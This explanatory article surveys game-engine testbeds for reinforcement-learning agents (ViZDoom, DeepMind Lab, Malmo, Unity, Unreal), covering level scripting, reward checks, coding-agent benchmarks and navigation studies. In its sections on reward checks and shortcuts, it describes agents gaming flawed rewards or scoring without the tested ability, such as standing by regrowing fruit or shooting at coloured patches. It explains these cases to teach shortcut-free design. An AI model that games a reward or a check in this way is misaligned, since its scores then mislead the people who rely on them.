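# Game-engine 3D environments as testbeds for reinforcement-learning agents: what they measure well and where they mislead

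## What is a game-engine testbed, and how does an agent play in it?

A game-engine testbed is a simulated 3D world, built from video game software, that researchers use to train and compare learning programs called agents. The game engine is the part of a game that draws the world, simulates its physics and runs its rules. Researchers take an engine such as the one behind Doom, Quake III Arena or Minecraft, replace the player's screen and keyboard with a programming interface through which the agent plays, and add their own maps, goals and scoring. The computer can repeat the same task thousands of times under the same conditions, so research groups can compare their agents' scores.

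Researchers have commonly used these worlds since 2016 in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. They treat the scores as evidence about navigation, memory, perception and the ability to learn new tasks. This interpretation is sometimes wrong, because an agent can score well on a "memory" task without remembering anything. Knowing exactly what the game and the agent send each other helps in judging such cases.

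### Observation, action, reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) divides play into steps. In the usual set-up, described in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), the environment produces an image at step t, called the observation x_t. The agent selects an action a_t and receives a number, the reward r_t. A marker c_t equals 1 if play continues and 0 if it has ended. An episode is one attempt from start to end. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

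ViZDoom is a testbed that a group at Poznan University of Technology made from the 1993 shooter Doom. In the first experiment described in *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016), the agent stands in a rectangular room with one motionless monster somewhere along the opposite wall. It can step left, step right or shoot. The agent earns 101 points for killing the monster and loses 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action. The episode ends when the monster dies or after 300 frames. An agent that steps sideways ten times and then hits with its first shot has taken eleven actions and scores 101 − 11 = 90. The agent receives only the images and the points, and nobody tells it what a monster is or that it should aim.

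Kempka and colleagues trained this agent with deep Q-learning, a method that DeepMind had made famous on Atari games. A neural network takes the image and estimates the future reward that would follow each possible action. At first the agent acts at random. Later it picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a random choice one time in ten. After each step, the training program compares the network's estimate with what happened and corrects the network a little. Training ran for 600,000 of these steps.

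"Future reward" here has a precise meaning. Most RL methods add up the coming rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Kempka and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a point 100 steps ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point now, and a point 400 steps ahead counts for less than 0.02. The more game time each step covers, the further ahead in the game the agent's training can effectively take rewards into account.

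### One step of play in DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab is the testbed that the AI company DeepMind built on the engine of Quake III Arena, a shooter from 1999. The agent's body is a floating orb with a movable camera. One step of play runs like this:

1. The engine draws the view from the camera as an image of 84 × 84 pixels. With three colour values for each pixel, that makes 21,168 numbers between 0 and 255.
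2. The agent's network takes these numbers in and puts out an action, which is a list of seven whole numbers.
3. The engine carries out the action for four consecutive frames of the game.
4. The engine returns one number, the reward from those frames. The agent's program then reads the new image, and the cycle starts again.

*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) reports the engine's speed at three image sizes, of which 84 × 84 is the smallest; researchers can ask for larger images. The names and ranges of the seven numbers in an action are in Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_dmlab* (2019), which connects the testbed to a training library. The first two numbers turn the camera, sideways and up or down, by −512 to 512 pixels per frame. The next two move the orb sideways and forward or back, each with the value −1, 0 or 1. The last three switch firing,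 jumping and crouching on or off. For instance, the action (20, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) turns the view sideways while the orb moves forward.

Together, the ranges allow about 75 million actions, far more than most learning methods can try, so researchers usually shorten the list. The default settings in the Horizon Robotics code leave ten actions, each changing only one of the seven numbers. An agent with this list cannot turn and walk in the same step, and it cannot fire at all, although the engine permits both. Agents whose scores on the same level appear in two different papers may therefore have had quite different controls.

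After the engine delivers an observation, the game pauses until the agent sends its next action, so a large, slow network misses nothing. ViZDoom, described by Kempka and colleagues, also has asynchronous modes, in which the game runs at a constant 35 frames per second and an agent that takes too long misses frames. In its synchronous modes, the engine waits for the agent and runs deterministically, so an experimenter can reproduce a run exactly. RL researchers nearly always want the synchronous modes, whereas human players have to act in real time.

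Holding each action for several frames is called action repeat, or frame skipping. It saves computing, since with a repeat of four the network makes a quarter as many decisions, and it also changes how well the agent learns. Kempka and colleagues trained agents in the monster room with 0 to 40 skipped frames. Learning was slowest with no skipping, and more skipping generally made it faster and smoother. The discount explains part of this. With γ at 0.99 and no repeat, a reward 400 frames away loses almost all its value. With a repeat of four, it is only 100 decisions away and keeps more than a third of its value. However, control is coarser because the agent cannot correct its aim between decisions.

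Besides the ordinary picture, DeepMind Lab offers a second image format that adds to each pixel the distance to the surface shown there, much as a robot's range sensor would report it. The engine can also report how fast the agent is moving and turning, as two sets of three numbers. Beattie and colleagues found pixels and reward sufficient for training and suggested the extra data for analysis. Comparisons of old results need to account for whether the agent received this data. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2020) lists a fix for a bug that had erased the turning speed whenever a researcher also requested images.

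### Why researchers moved from Atari to first-person 3D

Before 2016, the standard test for agents that learn from images was a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Kempka and colleagues list its drawbacks for their purposes: the games are two-dimensional, look nothing like the real world, and show the action from outside, whereas a mobile robot has a camera on its own body. The best learning agents had also overtaken human players on average, which left less to measure.

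In most Atari games, the screen shows nearly the whole situation. In a first-person world, the agent has an egocentric view, which covers only what lies in front of it, and walls and objects hide some of that. RL researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the current view does not show everything needed to act well. The camera moves only if the agent moves it, so gathering information becomes part of the task and takes time. Because the agent can stand anywhere and face any direction in continuous space, it hardly ever receives exactly the same image of a place twice.

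AI researchers had used shooters before 2016. In the earlier work that Kempka and colleagues review, the programs mostly received the positions of walls, enemies and items directly from the engine state, the game's internal record, which human players can't access. The new step in 2016 was to give programs the pixels instead.

Beattie and colleagues also argued that the only general intelligence we know of came from evolution, development and learning in a physical world with animal senses. An unknown but possibly large part of it may result directly from the richness of that world, and may be unlikely to arise in a simpler one. Robots would be the obvious way to pursue this idea, but they are expensive and can only learn in real time. A detailed enough simulation offers some of the same richness and can run faster. In *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, the announcement for general readers, Beattie,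 Leibo and colleagues (2016) went a little further. They suggested that intelligence may be fundamentally easier to develop in a first-person 3D world, and that a person who had grown up inside Pac-Man would probably not have become very intelligent.

The argument rests on a single case, life on Earth, which cannot show whether intelligence came from visual richness, social life, sheer time or something else. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018), in *Unity*, separate four kinds of complexity (sensory, physical, task-logical and social) and point out that the board game Go is very hard with none of the first two. They also note that DeepMind Lab's graphics and physics were decades old, so its world was far from the physical one it was supposed to represent. General-purpose AI models have since acquired broad abilities without learning in such worlds, though Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026),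 in *Player-1*, report that games remain difficult for them. None of this makes the worlds less useful for measurement, because a first-person maze can test navigation whether or not intelligence comes from mazes.

### Agents with and without memory

Under partial observability, the current image may not contain everything the agent needs, so its network must be able to retain information from earlier images, which not every network can do.

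A memoryless agent chooses each action from the current view alone. The agent in the ViZDoom monster room is one. Its input is the latest frame, shrunk to 60 × 45 pixels in colour. Two layers of small filters pick out visual patterns, a further layer of 800 units combines them, and eight outputs give the estimated value of the eight possible button combinations. Nothing survives from one frame to the next. In that room nothing has to, since the monster does not move and the task is to line up with it and shoot. Put the same network in a maze and it will do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, however often it has already been down that corridor. (It may vary if its policy includes some randomness, but it will not vary sensibly.)

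A recurrent agent has an internal state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), and the policy chooses a_t from h_t.

Anything the function f writes into h can influence an action hundreds of steps later, and training determines what f keeps. The supplement to *UnrealZoo* (2025), a collection of photorealistic worlds, describes a typical network of this kind. Four filter layers process the image, here a map of labelled objects instead of raw colour. Next come a layer of 256 units and a long short-term memory (LSTM) of 128 units, a widely used recurrent design in which learned gates control what enters and leaves the state. The network joins the result to the target's relative position and passes it to two outputs, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates future reward for use in training.

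Some agents lie in between and receive a short window of recent frames. This lets them tell which way a ball is flying, which a still image can't show. For example, the game-playing models of Ouyang and colleagues receive only the last two screens with the actions taken, plus two earlier actions without their screens.

In DeepMind Lab's random-goal mazes, the layout stays fixed but the goal is in a new place each episode. Beattie and colleagues describe the best policy as searching for the goal once, then using knowledge of the maze to return to it quickly from anywhere. The network can store the fixed layout in its weights, but it has to keep each episode's goal location in its recurrent state.

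An agent with a recurrent state may still store nothing useful in it. *JAXenstein* (2026), a lightweight benchmark with its own versions of ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab mazes, tested three recurrent agents that explored in different ways. All three did poorly on a static maze, the easiest navigation level in the set. These trials show that an agent also has to explore well enough to find something worth storing. Because every agent was recurrent, they can't show how much the memory contributed.

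### The platforms, from Doom to Unreal

ViZDoom came first, in the spring of 2016. Its developers did not want to write a 3D world from scratch, so they compared seven well-known shooters against nine requirements, including open source code, small size, speed, full control over how the game runs, low image resolutions and easy tools for making new scenarios.

| Game | Engine | Verdict of Kempka and colleagues |
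|---|---|---|
| Doom | ZDoom | Chosen: open source, 40 MB on disk, low hardware demands, readable code |
| Quake III Arena | ioquake3 | No scripting; separate client and server programs |
| Doom 3 | id Tech 4 | Complex code, 2 GB on disk, Windows-only tools, scattered community |
| Half-Life 2 | Source | Closed code, no control of game speed, no direct access to the screen image |
| Unreal Tournament 2004 | Unreal Engine 2 | Closed code, no control of game speed, no direct access to the screen image |
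| Unreal Tournament (then unreleased) | Unreal Engine 4 | High hardware demands, more than 10 GB on disk |
| Cube | Cube Engine | Simple code and a good map editor, but no update since 2005 and few users |

Of the games considered, only Doom could draw its images on the computer's main processor, without a graphics card, so it runs on a remote server with no display and the learning program can read each image directly from memory. Some of the other criteria were less rigorous, such as "brand recognition", a count of Google results that Doom won with 31.5 million. One drawback, which the makers admit in a footnote, is that Doom's world is not truly three-dimensional.

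The Poznan group called rejecting Quake III a hard decision. Later that year DeepMind released a testbed built on that engine. DeepMind's engineers made up for the missing scripting by adding a level-building interface in the small programming language Lua, and they put the lock-step control on top. The Poznan group's objections were sound for a small team that wanted something ready to use, but a company with more programmers could work around them.

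Project Malmo, from Microsoft Research, appeared between the two. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (2016) presented it as a layer on top of Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a world of blocks. Players can do much more in Minecraft than in a shooter, and Malmo experiments could range from navigation and survival to collaboration and problem solving. Juliani and colleagues later objected that the platform inherits Minecraft's blocky graphics and crude physics, and that researchers can set up only what the game's rules allow.

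DeepMind Lab followed in December 2016. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind makes AI training available to everyone*, it was previously called Labyrinth, the name used in DeepMind papers from before the release. It came with fruit-gathering levels, fixed and random mazes, and laser-tag arenas. It later grew to include DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks, and a simulated psychology laboratory.

Unity is a general engine that studios use to make games of every type. Its developer, Unity Technologies, added ML-Agents, a toolkit that connects Unity scenes to learning programs. Juliani and colleagues class ViZDoom, Malmo and DeepMind Lab as "domain-specific" platforms, each suited to one family of tasks, and argue that a modern commercial engine can in principle produce any environment a researcher might want. They all worked for Unity Technologies and so had an interest in this conclusion, but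 the distinction is useful. They also grant that Unreal, the rival engine, could do the same if somebody supplied the missing interface for AI research.

*UnrealZoo* runs on Unreal Engine 4 and 5, and its worlds include houses, supermarkets, temples and a medieval landscape of 16 square kilometres with more than 8,500 objects. *TongSIM* (2025) offers 115 scenarios on Unreal Engine 5.6, which researchers control from Python scripts. *VirtualEnv* (2026), also built on Unreal Engine 5, emphasizes instructions in ordinary language. In the newest of these platforms, *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), the agent still receives first-person images, but it reads its task in words and acts by calling named tools, for example to look around, move, or question a character, instead of sending a list of seven numbers as in DeepMind Lab. This interface suits language models much better than small networks trained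 from scratch.

### Which of them people still use

A platform's age is a poor guide to whether researchers still use it in 2026. ViZDoom, the oldest, is still maintained and used. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source RL software, released version 1.3.0 on 11 February 2026. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) list support for current versions of Python, access to the game's sounds and text messages, and the original Doom levels as ready-made tasks. The release also improves reproducibility by restarting animated wall textures with each episode, so that identical play produces identical images. In October 2026 Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on ten ViZDoom maps, with 50 attempts at each. Unity's toolkit is also actively maintained, with releases in February and April listed in Unity's *Changelog* (2026).

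Researchers still use DeepMind Lab, although it is no longer updated. Its last release was in December 2020, and the repository tracker Ecosyste.ms lists the last code change as January 2023. It is tedious to install because Google DeepMind's *DeepMind Lab* page offers only source code, with build files for Linux. Even so, Bredis and colleagues chose four of its "Rooms" levels in March 2026 as a hard test of memory and navigation, and gave every agent 50 million steps on them. One advantage of the lack of updates is that the levels stay the same from paper to paper. The Farama Foundation also provides an adapter in its *dm lab* documentation that connects the old interface to the one most RL code now uses.

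Malmo has fared worst. Two trackers, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* and Ecosyste.ms, date its last change to late 2023, though they disagree on the month. MOSAIC, a newer toolkit, still supports Malmo, but its *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)* page ties the platform to Minecraft 1.11.2, which is many years old. Researchers still use Minecraft, but now mostly through other software such as MineDojo, from which Ouyang and colleagues took 300 tasks.

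## How are custom levels built and scripted?

Platforms such as DeepMind Lab and ViZDoom provide the engine and the interface, and researchers define a task by building a level. A level consists of its geometry, which is the layout of walls, floors and doors, and a script that determines where the agent starts, which objects appear, what earns reward and when the attempt ends. Changing one line of the script can make the same layout test quite different abilities.

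### Authoring in DeepMind Lab

Lab's levels are Quake III Arena levels, so designers can build them with existing tools for that game. Beattie and colleagues suggest a free visual editor such as GtkRadiant, where the designer draws walls and floors as solid blocks, picks a texture for each surface, and saves the result as a .map file. Two programs included with Lab then process this file. The first, q3map2, compiles the geometry into a form the engine can load, and the second, bspc, calculates where bots (characters controlled by the game) can walk. The finished level is a .pk3 file, which is a ZIP archive of the geometry, navigation data and textures.

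Compiling is slow, which matters when an experiment needs a new map for every episode. Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2018 release notes that building maps takes a lot of computation. The release includes more ready-made maps, adds a cache for compiled levels, and limits one family of generated levels, the "skymazes", to 100,000 distinct layouts so that computers can reuse the compiled versions.

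Lab also accepts text levels, since drawing a maze's blocks in an editor is more work than necessary. Each character in the plain text file stands for one square of the floor plan. An asterisk is a wall, P is a place where the agent can start, and H and I are doors. Lab turns the characters into 3D corridors with textured walls.

Programs can also write level files. DeepMind has released Lab's maze generator separately as *LabMaze*. It digs a corridor in random directions until it has nowhere left to dig, then backtracks to the last square that still has an undug neighbour and continues from there. Settings simplify the paths or add rooms. Lab's *random_maze* level has a new layout in every episode, and DeepMind (2016) presented such levels as a test of how an agent copes with unfamiliar environments.

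Everything else goes into a Lua script. The script can place pickups (objects that the agent collects by touching them), add bots, give rewards, restart the level, show messages and define custom observations beyond the usual image. In later releases, a script can also place objects anywhere during play, define new actions, read the position of the player's eyes, change the wall textures and check whether a straight line between two points is clear. By combining this last check with a test of viewing angle, an author could reward an agent for looking at an object without touching it. Psychlab, the simulated psychology laboratory, consists of scripts that show experiments on a screen inside the world.

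### A small maze, line by line

Here is a maze drawn as text. In this example G marks four squares where the goal may appear, and A marks fruit.

```
***********
*G   A   G*
* *** *** *
* *  P  * *
* * *** * *
*GA  *  AG*
***********
```

The script, in simplified form (the real Lua is wordier), has six lines:

```
1  when an episode starts:  goal = one of the four G squares, at random
2                           put fruit worth 1 on every A
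3                           put the agent on P
4  agent touches fruit:     add 1 and remove the fruit
5  agent touches the goal:  add 10 and put the agent back on P
6  after 90 seconds:        end the episode
```

The default episode length in DeepMind's list of level settings is 90 seconds, and DeepMind describes an episode as one run that may contain many restarts. Line 5 uses these restarts to return the agent to P each time it finds the goal, which stays in the same place until the episode ends.

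Every G is six squares from P. Suppose the agent walks one square per second and must reach a corner to find out whether the goal is there. A good search reaches the lower left corner after 6 seconds, the upper left after 10, the upper right after 18 and the lower right after 22. An agent with memory searches once and then needs 6 seconds for each further visit. It reaches the goal 15, 14, 13 or 12 times, depending on the corner, and earns 135 points on average, not counting the fruit.

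A memoryless agent can follow the same search route if the walls look different enough for it to recognise each place, but it has to repeat the search after every return to P. It reaches the goal 15, 9, 5 or 4 times and averages 82.5 points. This is 61% of the score of the agent with memory, even though the level's author might well describe it as a memory test.

Small edits to the script change these numbers:

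| Script | With memory | Memoryless | What a high score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 135 | 82.5 | Finding the goal, then remembering where it is |
| Line 1: the goal is always in the lower left corner | 150 | 150 | Learning one route during training |
| Line 1 also paints the wall beside P in a colour that depends on the goal's corner | 150 | 150 | Learning which colour goes with which corner |

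With a fixed goal and a fixed start, the agent doesn't need to see, because it can repeat one sequence of moves that it learned in training. Changing line 3 to start the agent on a random square makes vision necessary again, because the agent must work out where it is before choosing a direction. Lab's *nav_maze_static* levels have a fixed goal and a random start, and its *nav_maze_random_goal* levels move the goal as well.

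Fruit can also weaken the memory test. It does not grow back within an episode, so a bare square where fruit normally lies is a visible sign that the agent has already been there, which even a memoryless agent can learn to use.

### The same job in ViZDoom and Unity

A custom level in ViZDoom is called a scenario. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) recommends two free editors from the Doom community, Doom Builder 2 and SLADE 3. In both, the designer can draw the map, write the game's rules in the Action Code Script language, and test the result without leaving the editor. The most common settings need no script. ViZDoom lets the designer directly set a reward for staying alive or a penalty for dying, the buttons the agent may press, and the maximum length of an episode. The loss of 1 point per action in the monster room is one such setting.

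The maze above would be easy to build in ViZDoom if its walls are fixed. Wydmuch and colleagues concede that scenarios with a lot of random geometry may take more work in ViZDoom than in Lab or in Malmo, the Minecraft platform. One tool for this, *maze explorer*, generates Doom mazes programmatically and has settings for their size and how much they vary.

ViZDoom's developers found the Quake editor burdensome and noted that Malmo has no visual editor. Malmo users define scenarios in XML, a structured text format, and control them through the programming interface, which gives full access to the state of the world while the game runs. ViZDoom's developers were judging competing platforms, but DeepMind's decision to add text levels fits their complaint about Quake's editor.

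Unity, by contrast, has no existing game underneath. An author builds a Scene, a starting state of the world, out of GameObjects. Each GameObject gets its behaviour from the components attached to it. A mesh component gives it a shape, a rigid-body component puts it under the control of the physics simulator, and a renderer component determines how it is drawn. Authors can write further components in C#. In the maze, each wall would be a GameObject, and so would the goal, which would have a small script that reacts when the agent touches it.

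The ML-Agents toolkit provides components for turning a Unity scene into a testbed. The developer attaches an Agent script to the GameObject that the learning program will control and writes three functions, which reset the scene when an episode begins, collect observations, and carry out actions. Other components attach a camera as a sensor or set how often the agent makes decisions. The script calls functions to add rewards and end the episode. With Animal-AI, a Unity testbed modelled on animal experiments, researchers can skip most of this work and describe each arena in a text file.

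### Why DeepMind moved to Unity

*Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explains why DeepMind wanted another platform in addition to Lab, which it had released four years earlier. Lab had worked well for navigation and laboratory psychology, but it offered only a first-person view and primitive physics. DeepMind defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the narrow range Lab could produce was a limitation.

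DeepMind wrote its own layer on top of Unity instead of using ML-Agents. The agent controls an Avatar, which has Actuators for acting and Sensors for observing. Developers create these by tagging variables in the C# code. For example, a variable tagged as an actuator named MOVE_BACK_FORWARD, with a range from −1 to 1, becomes one of the agent's controls. An Avatar need not be a body; Ward and colleagues give a factory's cooling system as a possible example.

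A separate object, the Task, defines which Avatar the agent controls, what reward it gets at each step, how an episode begins and when it ends. The Task also reports why an episode ended. An agent that has fallen into a pit can earn no more reward, but one that ran out of time could have earned more if the episode had continued. A learning program that confuses the two cases will estimate future reward wrongly.

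Since Tasks are separate from Scenes, authors can combine one set of rules with many worlds. Several agents can also share a world with different Tasks.

Unity normally lengthens the interval between simulated frames when a scene is slow to compute, so that the game keeps pace with real time. This makes results depend on the computer's speed, so DeepMind fixed the interval, by default at 33 milliseconds. The Task controls how many frames pass before the agent acts again. In a building task called Construction, the agent places one block and the simulation runs until everything has come to rest, so a single decision may cover many frames.

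DeepMind packaged each finished environment in a container, which bundles the program with all the software it depends on, so another laboratory can run the same version later. Agents connect to the environment over a network protocol that DeepMind released as open source. Ward and colleagues accept that their design is less suited than ML-Agents to putting a trained agent back into a game, for instance as a computer-controlled character.

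The environments DeepMind built this way include the 2D block-building task, eight exploration tasks in which the agent must use objects to reach a large apple, and eight tasks from a memory suite. In four of the memory tasks, the agent must find the difference between two nearly identical scenes. The block-building task's 2D world and physics would have been impractical in Lab.

### Checking success against engine state

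Line 5 of the maze script checks for success by comparing the agent's position with the goal's, both of which the engine records. Scripts normally score game-engine tasks this way, by checking engine state. The alternative is for a human or AI judge to watch the play and decide whether the agent succeeded.

A new kind of benchmark, in which AI coding agents write game content and a grader decides whether it works, offers evidence on how automated tests compare with expert review. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) graded 1,210 submissions with hidden tests that read the state of the running Unreal Engine. When they graded all the submissions again, every verdict was the same. Two experts also reviewed submissions by hand. They initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 that both had seen, because the task description was ambiguous or the behaviour was hard to interpret.

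AI judges can be consistent without being accurate. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays each submitted game with recorded mouse and keyboard input and has a model score the resulting frames against a rubric. When the model scored the same material ten times, its scores barely changed. But in a small comparison covering three types of game, it gave an average of 26.0 out of 100, while human markers gave 22.7. For idle games, in which progress mostly happens by itself, the gap was almost 9 points. The model scored content and artwork higher than people did, and screen readability lower.

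An engine-state check is cheaper and more exact than any judge for deciding whether an agent reached a goal, but it can't grade everything. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) grades Unreal projects entirely by fixed checks, so it leaves out creative tasks whose success depends on how something looks.

The check that awards points still has to be correct, because an agent learns from the points it receives. Google DeepMind's release notes list several mistakes in Lab's reward code. Until January 2018, the function that adds points did not handle negative scores properly. Until May 2018, it failed on the last frame of an episode, so an agent that reached a goal then might not get the points. A shared reward script also had player numbers off by one.

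In Craftium, a testbed built on the Minecraft-like open-source engine Luanti, the function set_reward is easy to misuse. According to Craftium's *Extensions to Luanti's Lua API*, a reward set with it stays in force at every later step until the script changes it. An author who writes set_reward(10) for touching the goal and forgets to reset it gives the agent 10 points per step from then on. Another function, set_reward_once, applies the reward for one step only.

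Other checks work as written but still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the maze's designer lets fruit grow back after one second to make exploring more attractive. An agent that walks to the nearest fruit and stays there then collects about 89 points in an episode, while the memoryless searcher averages 82.5 from goals. A learning program that never develops memory is therefore likely to settle on standing still.

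Checks can also measure a sign of success that can appear even when a submission fails. One task set by Wu and colleagues asks for a gliding ability that slows a character's fall and uses up its power. In seven submissions the ability switched on correctly, and in six of those it used power, but the character did not glide in any of them. A check for "ability active" or "power falling" would have passed most of them. On ten such tasks, between 42% and 50% of the submissions that met the requirements for saved files failed when the game ran, depending on the editing tools.

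La and colleagues measured the same gap for programming tasks. Of 493 submissions that passed every test on isolated parts of the program, 209 failed at least one test in a full game session. Their multiplayer tests also checked the state of a second player's copy of the world, which caught 64 submissions that had passed every other check.

Since checks are programs, researchers can test them. La and colleagues planted single faults in 567 copies of correct solutions, and their tests rejected 550. Dong, Wang and colleagues (*From Code to Playable Systems*, 2026) require more before they accept a task. A reference game must score at least 90 out of 100, a second correct game with a deliberately different structure must score almost the same, the empty starting project must score no more than 6, and the checks must catch four versions with deliberate faults. The second correct game helps detect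 checks that are too narrow and could reject a good solution their author did not think of.

A researcher can do the same for the maze. A scripted walker given the goal's location should score 150 plus the points for any fruit on its route, and an agent that never moves should score 0.

### Closing off shortcuts

Even a correct check does not show how the agent earned its points. The agent may have used a shortcut, which is a way of scoring well without the ability the task was meant to test. Level designers try to remove shortcuts by varying whatever should not matter.

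Lab's laser-tag levels give the agent 1 point for each bot it tags, and are meant to test aiming, planning and the ability to pick out moving opponents in a busy scene. If all bots were bright red, the agent could learn to shoot at red patches. In two of the four original levels, *lt_horseshoe_color* and *lt_space_bounce_hard*, the script gives the bots random colours and textures at the start of every episode so that, as Beattie and colleagues explain, the agent cannot rely on colour to detect them.

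This control removes one shortcut but leaves others. Bots still move, so an agent could learn to shoot at anything that moves against a still background. That is harmless if the level is meant to study aim, but a problem if it is meant to study object recognition.

Lab also lets authors mark a whole level as test-only. It then won't run that level unless the user turns on the allowHoldOutLevels setting, which makes it harder to train on test levels by accident. Another setting, mixerSeed, changes the behaviour of all the random number generators at once, so a researcher can generate different random mazes for training and testing from the same script.

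### Can AI agents build the levels?

Coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, might take over much of the skilled labour of writing and checking levels. Dong and colleagues note that such agents have already begun to build simulators for training other AI systems. Several benchmarks from 2026 test them in real engines, and the results depend heavily on the size of the job.

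Agents do best on single, well-described features. Wu and colleagues gave seven models 70 such tasks in Unreal Engine, with a limit of 40 minutes each. The models completed 78% of the C++ tasks with basic file tools and up to 88% with tools for controlling the editor. They did worse with Blueprint, Unreal's visual language, in which the author connects boxes in a diagram. On ten gameplay features that they had to build in both languages, the models completed 66% to 71% in C++ with the editor tools and 29% to 36% in Blueprint.

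Fitting a new feature into a large existing game is harder. The 110 tasks in GameEngineBench come from nine Unreal projects. For each task, La and colleagues removed a working feature and asked the agent to write it again from a description. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 46.4% of the tasks, and all eleven combinations of model and software failed the same 43 tasks. Only 24 of the 1,210 submissions failed to compile. Most of the other failed submissions built and ran but behaved wrongly, for example by doing things in the wrong order or showing different states to different players. The agents were told not to run the editor or its tests, so they worked without seeing their code run.

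*GameDevBench*, by Chi, Fang and colleagues, collects 333 tasks from online tutorials. The best agent solved 53.8% of them. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0% when it received images or video of its work.

Whole games are the hardest to build. GameCraft-Bench tests models on making 140 complete 2D games in Godot, an open-source engine that stores its scenes as text and is easy to run automatically. The best of seven set-ups, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 41.46 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 39.49. These scores measure average quality, not the share of games finished. Opus 4.7 scored 55 for basic mechanics and 37 for art and presentation. Some low scores reflect missed instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 2.15, often failed to submit a usable gameplay recording, so the judge had nothing to assess.

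Dong and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, in October 2026, with 50 games on five engines, including Unity and Unreal. Their grader sends real input to each game and tries to play it to the end. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.0 of the 90 points that don't depend on appearance, and no other set-up scored more than 41. Across all models, the grader could reach the ending in only 16% of runs. Engineers who directed coding agents for 6 to 14 hours per game averaged 87.3, so the tools can do the work when a person guides them.

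In five of six comparisons, the same games scored higher on Unity or Unreal than on a lighter engine, probably because the large engines report more errors before the game starts.

A research level like the maze is much closer in size to Wu's single features than to a complete game, so current coding agents can probably write a usable draft of it. The danger is mistakes that don't stop the program. If the goal appears in only three of the maze's four corners, the level will still load, run and give rewards, and a learning agent can train on it for millions of steps before anyone notices.

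Playing the level is the best way to find such mistakes, but coding agents do little of it on their own. In Dong and colleagues' runs, no set-up used more than about 13% of its steps to play or look at its game, and about nine in ten runs ended before the one-hour limit. When the researchers gave three of the models written instructions to play through every requirement, repair what failed and replay the affected parts, the average score on 15 hard games rose by 14 to 24 points.

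## What does a navigation score show?

The small maze in the previous section showed that a high score on a navigation level can come from learning the maze during training, searching efficiently, or remembering where the goal was a minute ago. Two early studies, from 2016 and 2018, developed ways to separate these causes. Their agents are now outdated, but the same questions apply to the agents of 2026.

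### Five mazes in DeepMind Lab

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in five DeepMind Lab mazes to find out whether an agent with no built-in map would learn to navigate if it earned points only for goals and fruit. A goal was worth 10 points, a strawberry 2 and an apple 1. After each goal, the agent reappeared at a random place, facing a random direction.

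In two of the mazes, one of 5 × 10 squares and one of 9 × 15, the goal and fruit never moved. Two more mazes had comparable layouts, but the goal and fruit moved at the start of each episode. The fifth, the I-maze, resembles the mazes psychologists use to test rats. The agent starts in a central corridor, and the goal is out of sight in an alcove at the end of one of four arms. The arm changes from episode to episode. The walls of each maze never changed, and the researchers tested each agent only in mazes where it had trained.

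They compared a memoryless agent, a recurrent agent with one LSTM (the gated memory network described earlier), and a larger agent with two LSTMs, which also received its own speed, its last action and its last reward. Goals are rare, so an agent learning from reward alone gets little information per step. The researchers therefore gave some versions auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions that the network learns to make during training:

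- **Depth prediction.** From the colour image, the network estimates how far away the surfaces are in a grid of 4 × 16 patches, choosing one of eight distance bands for each patch. The engine supplies the right answers.
- **Loop closure.** The network predicts whether the agent has come back to a place it visited earlier in the episode. To produce the right answers, the researchers tracked the agent's position by adding up its movements. They marked a step as a loop if the agent was within one square of an earlier position and had been at least two squares away in between.

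Training then adjusts the network to reduce these prediction errors as well as to increase reward. Learning to make the predictions trains the network to extract information that is useful for moving about, although the agent does not use the predictions themselves to choose its actions. Depth prediction worked best when made from the second LSTM. Giving the agent depth as an additional input helped less than making the agent predict it. On most of the mazes, an agent with all the auxiliary tasks, including loop closure, learned much faster than one with none. In all five mazes, however, its final score was slightly below that of the agent with depth prediction alone.

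The researchers also trained a position decoder, a simple classifier that predicts which square the agent is in from the agent's internal state. For the memoryless agent, it uses the features that the network computes from the current image. Training the decoder does not change the agent, so the decoder can only use information already in the agent's internal state.

| Maze | Agent | Points (share of human score) | First find | Later finds | Position decoded correctly |
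|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | Memoryless | 79 (83%) | 8.8 s | 8.7 s | 64% |
| | Depth-predicting | 119 (125%) | 5.9 s | 5.4 s | 95% |
| Large, fixed goal | Memoryless | 81 (47%) | 24.2 s | 22.9 s | 56% |
| | Depth-predicting | 200 (116%) | 10.9 s | 11.0 s | 94% |
| Small, random goal | Memoryless | 61 (58%) | 11.0 s | 9.9 s | 52% |
| | Depth-predicting | 96 (91%) | 14.0 s | 7.1 s | 86% |
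| Large, random goal | Memoryless | 69 (40%) | 27.3 s | 28.2 s | 30% |
| | Depth-predicting | 103 (59%) | 15.4 s | 15.0 s | 72% |
| I-maze | Memoryless | 98 (no human score) | 9.3 s | 9.0 s | 42% |
| | Depth-predicting | 268 (no human score) | 8.8 s | 2.5 s | 62% |

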